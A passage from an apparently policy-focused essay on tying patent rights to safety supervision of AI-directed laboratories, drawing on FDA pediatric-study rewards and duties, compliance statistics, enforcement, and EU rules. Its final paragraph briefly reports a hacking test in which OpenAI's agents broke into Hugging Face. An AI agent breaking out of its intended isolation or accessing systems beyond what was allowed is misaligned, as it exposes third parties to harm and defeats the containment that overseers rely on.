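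The agency couldn't copy the FDA's practice of rewarding trials even when the results are bad. A trial showing that a drug fails in children is still useful, because the drug's label then carries a warning for doctors. But if a laboratory's staff miss most of the planted errors, the work should stop until they improve. The company would therefore need to pass the test to earn the patent, which would give it a reason to seek out easy tests or warn its staff beforehand.

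Even a good test would work only where the patent was worth more than the safety work cost. In the earlier illustration, a patent added $45 million to the value of the molecule, so the company would readily spend $550,000 a year to get one. If all the patents from a project were worth only $300,000, the company would give them up and could run the laboratory unsupervised.

The law could also extend protection to compensate companies for the time that checks take. If a two-month check cost a company $20 million in sales this year, two extra months of protection ten years later would be worth about $12 million today at 5 per cent interest. The company would need a little over three extra months to break even.

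### Rules that apply without a right

American drug law also allows a comparison with direct regulation. Since 2003, the Pediatric Research Equity Act has required companies to test certain new drugs in children, with no reward. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) covers 1,313 label changes between 1998 and 2024. The agency attributes 838 of them to the requirement alone, 261 to the reward alone and 132 to both.

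Those totals don't show that the duty works three times as well. The FDA doesn't expect to offer the reward solely for studies that the duty already requires, so some studies that might have earned the reward are now done under the duty instead. The reward can also apply to drugs that the duty doesn't cover, including most drugs for rare diseases. But the duty applies to a drug that children need even if it sells badly.

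Companies often complete required pediatric studies late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) examined drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed 24 per cent by the original deadline. Ten years after approval, they had completed about 60 per cent, although 92 per cent were due by then.

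Weak enforcement may be one reason. Karst (2026), in *The Dark Side of PREA*, explains that a late company used to risk being named on a public list and, at worst, a court order or the seizure of its drug. In February 2026 Congress added possible fines and imprisonment where a company hasn't shown due diligence. Karst also describes a possible way to avoid the duty, in which a company wins approval for a generic copy of its own drug, which the duty doesn't cover, and then withdraws the original. Karst knows of no such copy that the FDA has approved.

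The EU uses both methods. *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use* requires companies to study new medicines in children and lets them earn a six-month extension by complying. A legislature could similarly require supervision in every laboratory where AI directs dangerous experiments and refuse patents to companies that break the rule. Losing a patent worth $45 million might deter the drug company more than a fine would. A company with no patent at stake would face only the fine, so the regulator would still have to inspect its laboratory.

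Some dangerous work, such as the hacking test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, produces nothing that anyone wants to own. A condition on the right to own AI output wouldn't have applied to that test, but a safety rule could have required OpenAI to prove that the agents were isolated before the test started.
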